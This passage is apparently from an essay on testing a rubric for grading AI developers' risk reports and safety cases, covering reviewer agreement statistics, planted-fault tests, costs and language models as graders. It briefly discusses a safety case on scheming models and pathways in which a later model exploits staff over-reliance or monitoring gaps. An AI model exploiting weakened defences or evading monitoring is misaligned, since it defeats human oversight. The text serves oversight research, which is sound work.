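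A fail also doesn't mean the risk is high. Reviewers with evidence from outside the report, as METR had in May, can give their own view of the risk separately.

### Do specific questions help reviewers agree?

The anchors for 3c could apply to a survey, an experiment or a benchmark, so a reviewer still has to work out what they mean for a particular report. Someone could work this out in advance and write questions specific to that report. For the February report, one question might be whether the survey could distinguish a 1% chance from a 40% chance.

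The best evidence on whether this helps comes from Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*. They studied the logic of long reports that AI models had written after searching the web. Three trained people compared 200 pairs of reports and said which was more logical, or called it a tie. They did this under three conditions:

| Instructions | Same answer from two people | Fleiss's kappa |
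| --- | --- | --- |
| No rubric | 70.1% | 0.37 |
| General rubric with eight criteria | 78.7% | 0.67 |
| Rubric written for each pair | 81.7% | 0.71 |

The general rubric seems to have helped a lot, since raw agreement rose by almost nine percentage points, but kappa exaggerates the improvement. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement without a rubric but only about 36% with the general one, because with the rubric people spread their answers more evenly over the three options. If chance agreement had stayed at 53%, kappa would have risen to about 0.55 rather than 0.67.

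The further gain from the specific rubric was three points, which could easily be chance with 200 pairs. Practice may also have contributed if the same three people judged the same pairs under each condition in turn. But the specific rubric did at least as well as the general one on all eight criteria, which is mildly encouraging.

Agreement on some individual criteria is more encouraging for grading arguments. With the specific rubric, kappa was 0.78 for whether the evidence was sufficient and relevant and 0.73 for whether the reasoning linked it to the conclusion, although people might be expected to agree less on such questions than on clearer ones. Agreement was lowest, at 0.42, on whether a report contradicted itself, perhaps because a reader has to remember two passages that are far apart. That would be even harder in a 186-page risk report, so reviewers could list the important figures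 and definitions as they read.

None of this shows that reviewers would agree as well on a risk report. It is easier to agree on which of two reports is better than on a mark for one report, because two people with very different standards can still prefer the same one. Also, nobody wrote those reports to defend a product.

An AI model wrote the specific rubrics after seeing both reports. For each criterion, it gave a question to ask, places to look, and a good and a bad example. These details may have guided all three people towards the model's opinion, which would increase agreement even if that opinion was wrong.

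Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, avoided this by having people write criteria from the task alone, before seeing any answers. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers to questions on subjects such as coding and science, and asked AI models to choose the better answer in each pair. The models were less accurate with criteria written by a model than with the human ones, a gap of 27%. They were fairly good at checking explicit instructions but often missed requirements that a human expert would consider obvious.

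Someone who isn't a reviewer and doesn't work for the developer should therefore write the specific questions for a risk report, after reading the developer's claims but before reading its evidence. The 14 general criteria would stay the same, so that people could still compare reports from different companies.

Organisers may want AI models to do the marking as well, since they are much faster than people. Zhao and colleagues tested several by inserting faults into reports. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, was relatively easy to fool when a step in the reasoning was missing, apparently because it supplied the step itself. Other models preferred longer reports even when the logic was the same. Newer models may do better, but anyone who uses them should run a similar test first.

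### Would fixed criteria miss new risks?

AI changes so fast that any fixed list of criteria could soon be out of date. British safety regulation had this problem in the 1970s. According to Graydon and Holloway, an official committee found that detailed workplace rules took so long to make that they were often out of date by the time they took effect or shortly afterwards, and that they encouraged people to comply without thinking. The UK introduced safety cases in response, so a rigid rubric for safety cases could bring back the problems they were meant to solve.

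The first fault is easier to avoid because none of the 14 criteria refers to a particular danger. When a developer reorganises its report, as Anthropic did between February and August 2026, the criteria can stay the same even though the specific questions have to change.

Criterion 2b brings new dangers into the rubric by having reviewers list their own pathways to harm before they read the developer's. When Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues analysed DeepMind's case in this way, they found some pathways that don't require a scheming model. For example, staff might rely on AI so heavily that the company's defences gradually weaken, and a later model could exploit this. A model might also cause severe harm simply by being unreliable.

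This works only if the reviewers can think of dangers that the developer missed, which is less likely if they all have the same training and read the same papers. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case included people with experience in system safety, AI governance and machine learning. They read the case separately before discussing it, to avoid influencing each other.

The criteria will sometimes need to change too, as Lee and Colley's did when researchers in Nigeria added decommissioning. To help find such gaps, reviewers could end the form by naming the most serious problem that no criterion covers. If reviewers of several reports name similar problems, the next version should include a criterion for them. Whoever maintains the rubric should then mark a few old reports with both versions, so that readers don't mistake a change in the rubric for a change in the reports.

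The second fault, compliance without thinking, is harder to prevent because a developer can prepare an answer to every published criterion. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used a method that is harder to prepare for, writing three *counter-cases*, or structured arguments against relying on the developer's case. In one, they argued that tests of a model can't justify using it without evidence about the company, such as how it develops and oversees its models. Aviation and nuclear regulators don't accept product tests alone either.

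Writing counter-cases takes time, and the whole DeepMind review took about four person-months. Developers who want to release a model soon won't wait that long for every report. Reviewers could save time by writing only one counter-case, aimed at whichever essential area looks strongest, because they are least likely to have looked for faults there.

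## How to test whether the rubric works

If the rubric works, different reviewers will give a document similar marks, and those marks will depend on how sound its argument is. Organisers could test reviewer agreement now, using public documents. Testing whether marks track soundness is harder because nobody has an answer key for a real risk report, but organisers can make a partial one by planting faults in a report.

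### A reliability study, step by step

1. The organisers choose about ten sections from safety cases and risk reports, each with its own conclusion, and one more for practice. For each section, they write the specific questions and decide which areas are essential.
2. They recruit six reviewers, for example two machine-learning researchers, two safety engineers from older industries and two specialists in dangers such as biological weapons. None of the six works for a developer or helped to write the rubric.
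3. The reviewers grade the practice section separately, compare their marks and ask about anything unclear. The organisers then fix the wording for the rest of the study.
4. Each reviewer grades all ten sections alone, in a random order, and gives a short reason for each mark.
5. The organisers publish every mark before anyone discusses them.
6. The reviewers form two panels of three. Each panel discusses its own members' marks and regrades the sections, without looking at the other panel's marks.
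7. The organisers report agreement on each criterion before and after the discussion, and how often reviewers fell on opposite sides of the pass mark.

Step 6 needs two panels because one panel's agreed marks can't show how closely another panel would match them. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of grant applications, describes sending the same applications to independent panels as the most direct test of a panel's reliability, though usually too expensive for a funder.

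In step 4, every reviewer grades every section so that the organisers can tell a harsh reviewer from a weak section. *Risk of bias and reporting completeness of randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of burns research, describes a design that requires less grading. Six reviewers share 30 studies. Each reviewer grades 15 studies, each study gets three grades, and every pair of reviewers has six studies in common. With ten sections, the same pattern would halve the work, but each pair would share only two sections.

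Agreement on an overall score can hide serious disagreement on individual criteria, which is why step 7 is needed. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compared the grades that different medical reviews had given to the same 74 trial reports. The summary scores agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.71, but kappa for the individual items ranged from 0.82 to −0.04.

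The organisers could also ask each reviewer to mark one section again several weeks later. This would measure what *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* calls test-retest reliability, the consistency of one reviewer over time. If reviewers disagree with their own earlier marks about as much as with each other, the disagreements probably come from vague wording or tiredness rather than different standards.

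### Too few documents

There are about ten suitable sections. Anthropic's pilot report and its report on Claude Opus 4.6 each argue for one main conclusion. The company's February 2026 report covers four kinds of risk, and its August report covers three. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming is the tenth.

Suppose six reviewers grade all ten sections and the intraclass correlation on some criterion is 0.5. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.24 to 0.80, so agreement could be anywhere from poor to very good. Using 20 reviewers would narrow the interval only slightly, to about 0.30 to 0.78, while having six reviewers grade 30 sections would narrow it to about 0.35 to 0.67.

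Grading section by section is much better than grading whole reports, because there would be only a handful of reports to grade. It also shows whether reviewers agree more about biological weapons, for example, than about automated research. But nine of the ten sections come from Anthropic and share authors, a format and some evidence. Reviewers who agree about Anthropic's reports might not agree about another developer's, and grading more Anthropic sections wouldn't show whether they do.

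If one section relies on monitoring and another describes gaps in that monitoring, reviewers who see only one of the sections also can't notice the problem. The study should therefore include at least one whole report.

The sections may also be too similar in quality to produce a high ICC. Organisers could widen the range by adding deliberately weakened versions, but they should report results with and without them, because obviously bad documents make agreement look better.

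### Training and instructions

The best evidence on training comes from medicine. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, publishes a tool for judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its result. These judgements, like the rubric's support marks, are about whether evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

*The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020) reports a test in which four people applied the current version of the tool, RoB 2, to 70 trials. The raters had substantial experience of reviewing research, but their agreement beyond chance on the overall judgement (kappa) was only 0.16.

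Two years later, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues tried to improve on this by writing instructions for one topic, cannabis treatments for multiple sclerosis (*Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials*, 2022). Before they wrote the instructions, agreement among four raters on five trials was slightly worse than chance (kappa −0.15). Afterwards, kappa was 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42 for the other 11. Part of the gain may have come from practice, and 16 trials is a small sample, but the result supports writing specific questions for each risk report instead of relying on general anchors.

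Training can have a much larger effect on reviewers' agreement than on their accuracy. Da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (*Effect of standardized training*, 2017) randomly assigned four doctoral students to either a one-hour lecture with optional reading or about eight hours of training with detailed instructions and ten practice articles. Each pair then graded 56 trials with the older version of Cochrane's tool.

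| | Lecture and reading | Eight hours of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kappa between the two students, by item | 0 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1 |
| Kappa between the pair's agreed grades and the experts', by item | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

The trained students agreed with each other perfectly on whether the people who measured the results knew which treatment each patient had received, but their kappa with the experts on this item was only 0.41. They had apparently learned the same rule but applied it differently from the experts. One of the two experts had also trained them, so their agreement with the experts partly reflects their learning one person's habits. With two students in each group, the study is too small to show how well this training would work for other people.

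Organisers who test the rubric should have someone other than the trainer produce any reference marks. They should train reviewers to apply the anchors without telling them what to think of a particular company's evidence.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Two reviewers can disagree because one is stricter or because they see different strengths and weaknesses. In this invented example, three reviewers mark four sections on one criterion.

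| | Section 1 | Section 2 | Section 3 | Section 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reviewer B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewer C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Reviewer B always gives one mark less than Reviewer A. Their ICC is 0.57 if strictness counts as an error and 1 if it doesn't. It should count here because, with a pass mark of 2, A passes three sections and B passes one. A clearer anchor for a 2 might solve the problem. A and C are equally strict on average, but they disagree about which sections are good, and moving the pass mark wouldn't help.

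With several criteria, a statistician can split each mark into parts:

mark = overall average + section + reviewer + criterion + (section × reviewer) + (section × criterion) + (reviewer × criterion) + remainder

A mixed-effects model, a standard statistical method, estimates how much of the variation comes from each part.

| Large part | What it means | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section | Some sections are better than others on most criteria | Nothing; the rubric should detect this |
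| Reviewer | Some reviewers are stricter on everything | Improve the anchors around the pass mark |
| Criterion | Some criteria are harder to satisfy | Check that the standard is the intended one |
| Section × reviewer | Reviewers disagree about which sections are good | Compare their reasons, and use more reviewers |
| Section × criterion | Sections have different strengths | Publish all the marks, not only a total |
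| Reviewer × criterion | Reviewers read a criterion differently | Rewrite that criterion |
| Remainder | Disagreement specific to one mark, or carelessness | Give reviewers more time, or use more of them |

Guo, Lai and colleagues used a simpler model of this kind in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026). Three clinicians graded each of 288 answers to questions about diabetes, and the model allowed for some cases being harder and some clinicians being stricter. A study of ten sections with only six reviewers would estimate differences in reviewers' strictness poorly, but it could still reveal a criterion that everyone interpreted differently.

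### Agreement in other fields

Expert judgements of AI safety can be very unreliable even with a detailed rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then graded 360 answers that AI models had given to invented messages about mental health. They used eight criteria, each with a description for every grade from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist, where 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the criteria. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers related to hallucinations and suicide, and least about those related to ADHD.

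Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for how clear they made the AI's limits, while another gave 3s, 4s and 5s. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that an answer deserved a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

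Jafari and colleagues' example doesn't quite support their conclusion that disagreements like this are about values and can't be resolved by better measurement. An anchor could state whether a 4 requires an explicit reminder, and all three psychiatrists could then check for one. They would still disagree about whether to require the reminder, but whoever wrote the rubric would have made that choice openly. For a risk report, the equivalent choice is how strong the evidence for "low" risk must be, which is why the rubric asks developers to define the word.

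The answers may also have been too similar for a high ICC. The psychiatrists' grades were typically only about half a point from their joint average.

An ICC can be misleading by itself, as grant review shows. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed nearly 90,000 reviews for four Norwegian funders, with scores from 1 to 7. Reviewers at the Foundation Dam were on average 0.54 points from an application's mean score, the smallest gap of the four funders. Yet Dam also had the lowest ICC for a single reviewer, 0.18, because its applications all got similar scores. The Kavli Trust had an average gap of 1.00 but a higher ICC, 0.26, because scores varied more between its applications. A study of risk reports should publish both the ICC and the average gap.

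The two studies differ on how much reviewers' strictness matters. The most lenient psychiatrist's average score was more than half a point above the strictest one's. At the Norwegian funders, adjusting every score for the reviewer's usual strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Nobody knows which pattern reviewers of risk reports would follow.

Hesselberg and colleagues also found about 15% more disagreement among reviewers chosen for their subject expertise than among general panel members. Experts may notice problems on which informed people differ, or they may get the most complicated applications. Recruiting better experts to apply the rubric could therefore lower agreement while improving the reviews.

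Medical reviewers often disagree about whether a trial's risk of bias is high or unclear, and a similar disagreement seems likely with AI reports. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared the grades Cochrane's reviewers published with those of outside reviewers who hadn't seen them. Kappa for the overall grade was 0.02 across 108 trials. For 45 of those trials, Cochrane's reviewers rated the risk of bias high and the outside reviewers rated it unclear. Reviewers using the rubric will face the same kind of choice between a 0 and "could not judge", so the practice section should include an example of each.

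*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose papers partly to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

Caban recommends Krippendorff's alpha when several reviewers use ordered marks such as 0 to 3. Caban also proposes a minimum of 0.80 when scores decide whether a company can deploy a system, and 0.70 for other safety scoring. These thresholds are one researcher's proposal, but organisers should choose some threshold before seeing the results.

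### How many reviewers?

Averaging several reviewers cancels out some of their individual errors. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps, where r is the reliability of one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.3, three reviewers reach 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56. Nine reach 0.79, so it takes ten to pass 0.8.

| Reliability of one reviewer | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
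| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 2 |

A reliability of 0.3 for a single reviewer would be about as good as the best result at the Norwegian funders or among the psychiatrists. At that level, each risk report would need ten qualified reviewers, and few organisations could find that many every time. Raising a single reviewer's reliability to 0.5 with better anchors and training would reduce the number to four, so that is worth trying first.

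The formula assumes that reviewers make their errors independently. If they all learned the same wrong rule, their average will be stable but wrong. The average can also be stable when reviewers disagree. If half of all experts would give a criterion a 3 and the other half a 1, a large panel will reliably average 2, a passing score that none of them would give.

The formula also doesn't apply directly to the rubric's overall result, which depends on the lowest marks rather than an average. A report that relies on both the model's limits and its safeguards has to get at least a 2 for support on ten criteria. Suppose it deserves exactly a 2 on all ten, and a reviewer wrongly gives a lower mark 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a single reviewer will fail this report 65% of the time. Taking the middle mark of three reviewers on each criterion reduces this to 25%, and using five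 reviewers reduces it to 8%.

Organisers should combine the reviewers' marks on each criterion before identifying the criterion with the lowest mark. They should also report how often separate panels reach the same overall result, because reviewers who agree on 90% of criteria may still disagree about whether a document passes.

### What the study would cost

Lee and colleagues allow three hours for reviewing a 50-page environmental statement. At that rate, grading ten sections of about 50 pages would take each reviewer 30 hours, or 180 hours for six reviewers. Training each reviewer for eight hours would add 48 hours, and having all six spend an hour discussing and regrading each section would add another 60, for a total of 288 hours.

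AI reports would take longer to grade because a conclusion may depend on how someone ran a test described in another document, and because reviewers have to list their own pathways to harm, assign up to 28 marks per section and explain them. Minozzi and Dwan's raters at first needed 168.5 minutes to assess a single clinical trial. That is nearly as long as Lee and colleagues allow for 50 pages, and most trial reports are much shorter. With written instructions, the time fell to 41 minutes.

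If grading an AI report took four times as long as Lee and colleagues suggest, the total would rise to 828 hours, about five months of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, the study would cost between $29,000 and $83,000, plus the organisers' time. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues spent about 40 hours on their practice round and instructions.

### Planting faults

Organisers can test validity by adding faults to a document and counting how many the reviewers find. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, did this with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers in turn, and the researchers had inserted nine major errors into each. On average, reviewers found 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

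If each reviewer independently found about 30% of the errors, a team of three would find roughly six of the nine. A real team would probably find fewer, because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors.

Training helped only slightly. According to Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, trained reviewers found 3.25 of the nine errors in this experiment, while untrained reviewers found 2.7. By contrast, da Costa and colleagues' trained students agreed almost perfectly, so it seems easier to teach people to apply the same rule than to notice a problem.

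A structured form may help more, at least with checking what a document reports. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 early-career researchers used an online checklist to judge whether trial manuscripts reported nine things properly. They were right about 6.39 of the nine on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. Random guessing would average 4.5. This result is encouraging for the rubric's reporting marks but provides little evidence about the support marks.

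For the rubric, each fault should affect one criterion. The organisers could make changes such as these:

| Criterion | Sound version | Version with a planted fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3b. Full ability | Testers gave the model the same tools that staff use | Testers gave it no tools, but the conclusion still covers use with tools |
| 3c. Strength | The lowest answer in a staff survey is "below 1%" | The lowest answer is "below 50%" |
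| 4a. Coverage | The list of filtered traffic includes contractors | The list omits contractors, without comment |
| 5b. Counter-evidence | The developer explains a monitoring failure and lowers its confidence | The developer mentions the failure, but its confidence stays the same |

Each reviewer would get either the sound or the faulty version at random, knowing only that some documents contain planted faults. If half the reviewers criticise the relevant passage in the faulty version and a tenth do so in the sound version, the difference of 40 percentage points is a fair measure of detection. Without the sound version, a reviewer who objected to everything would seem to detect every fault. The faulty version should also get a lower support mark on the affected criterion and about the same marks on unrelated ones.

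Reviewers may remember a famous report well enough to spot the change, so the organisers should use little-known documents or write new ones. The test also covers only faults that the organisers thought of and that someone could find from the text, so it excludes faults like the real gap in Anthropic's filters.

### Grading with and without private evidence

Another test is to compare marks for the public version of a report with marks for the version that includes confidential evidence. The developer would have to agree, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access. The organisers could randomly assign reviewers to one version or the other. Alternatively, the same people could grade the public version first and regrade it after seeing the rest. This would be cheaper, but they may be reluctant to change their minds.

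METR's experience suggests that private information could make reviewers more or less worried. Private answers mostly reassured its reviewers about Opus 4.6, while examples missing from the public August report made them more worried about monitoring. An average change of zero could therefore hide large changes in both directions, so the organisers should report the changes for each criterion and count how many "could not judge" marks become passes and how many become fails.

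If the marks for monitoring often fall when reviewers see private evidence, readers should put less trust in a good mark for monitoring that is based only on the public version. But companies willing to take part may have less to hide than others, in which case the test would make public versions look too trustworthy.

### Checking marks against later corrections

Sometimes a developer corrects a claim in a report, or an incident shows that a claim was wrong. If the support marks are valid, this should happen more often to claims with low marks.

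Medical journals publish corrections often enough for such a test. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* found corrections for 24 of 127 articles, or 19%. They covered 38 errors, six of them serious enough to affect the article's conclusions. A study of risk reports should also sort corrections by seriousness, because a wrong date is weak evidence about the quality of the argument.

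There would be few corrections at first. Suppose ten sections make eight claims each, and eight of the 80 claims later turn out to be wrong. If marks were unrelated to errors, about four of the eight would come from the lower-marked half of the sections. At least seven would have to come from that half before the result was unlikely to be chance, since seven or more would occur by chance only 2.8% of the time. A modest link between marks and errors would probably go unnoticed for years.

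Corrections also depend on how closely outsiders check a report. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct the pilot report, and a company that nobody questions may never correct anything. Comparing claims within the same report partly deals with this, but critics may still check the claims with low marks most closely. Reviewers have to submit their marks before the outcome is known, so it is too late to do this fairly for the missing filters, and the organisers should start with the next reports.

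### Language models as extra graders

A language model can grade a report in minutes, and running it ten times to check its consistency costs little, but consistent grades can still be wrong. A model that gave every criterion a 2 would be perfectly consistent, yet its grades wouldn't help readers distinguish a good report from a bad one.

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) found that models agreed with their own earlier grades much more than with human grades. Four models from spring 2025 each graded 100 trials twice with RoB 2. Kappa was 0.34 to 0.52 between a model's first and second grades, but only 0.06 to 0.13 between a model's grades and the published human grades. Most of the models flagged possible bias in too many trials.

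This doesn't prove that the models were bad at the task. In the first RoB 2 study, experienced reviewers agreed with each other only slightly better (kappa 0.16), and nobody can agree closely with an unreliable reference. The models are also well over a year old.

Models seem to do better when the text states the answer. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* cites accuracy above 85% with a simpler tool that relies on finding explicit statements, and worse results with RoB 2.

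Caban and three models separately coded the 55 papers, with a similar pattern. They agreed well on which measure of agreement each paper reported (alpha 0.83), but less well on whether that measure suited the study (alpha 0.54). When the models repeated the easier task, their answers were 95% to 100% consistent. Yet 8% to 10% of the quotations they gave as evidence in the study didn't appear in the papers. Organisers can check quotations automatically, and should before accepting a model's mark.

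Better instructions can help, but organisers need to test them on new documents to find out how much. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight models classified ten reports of AI incidents. The experts' weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Four of the models agreed with the experts' final labels for the level of risk less than chance would predict. The team then tried six revised prompts, and with the best one Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the agreement between the two experts on every scale. But the team tested the prompts on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, so part of the gain may not carry over to other incidents. It plans to set aside human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

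In MIT's study, the most consistent model gave the same answer 94% of the time and the least consistent 69%. Averaging repeated runs would make the less consistent model's answers steadier, but it can't remove an error that the model makes every time. Applied to those runs, the Spearman-Brown formula would give a misleadingly high estimate of reliability, because ten runs of one model aren't ten independent reviewers. Different models that learned from similar data may share errors too.

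Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used sensible checks when a model graded online discussions. They ran the model three times on each message, compared its grades with a second model's and had people check a random sample of 108 messages. For risk reports, planted faults would be a better check than human marks, because the test's organisers would know the right answer. The organisers could give the same faulty and sound versions to models and people, then compare how many faults each detects and how many false alarms each raises.

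Until a model does well on that test, organisers could use it to check the reporting marks and suggest doubts for people to investigate. They should publish its marks separately and not count it as a reviewer. A company's own model shouldn't be the only AI grader of that company's report.
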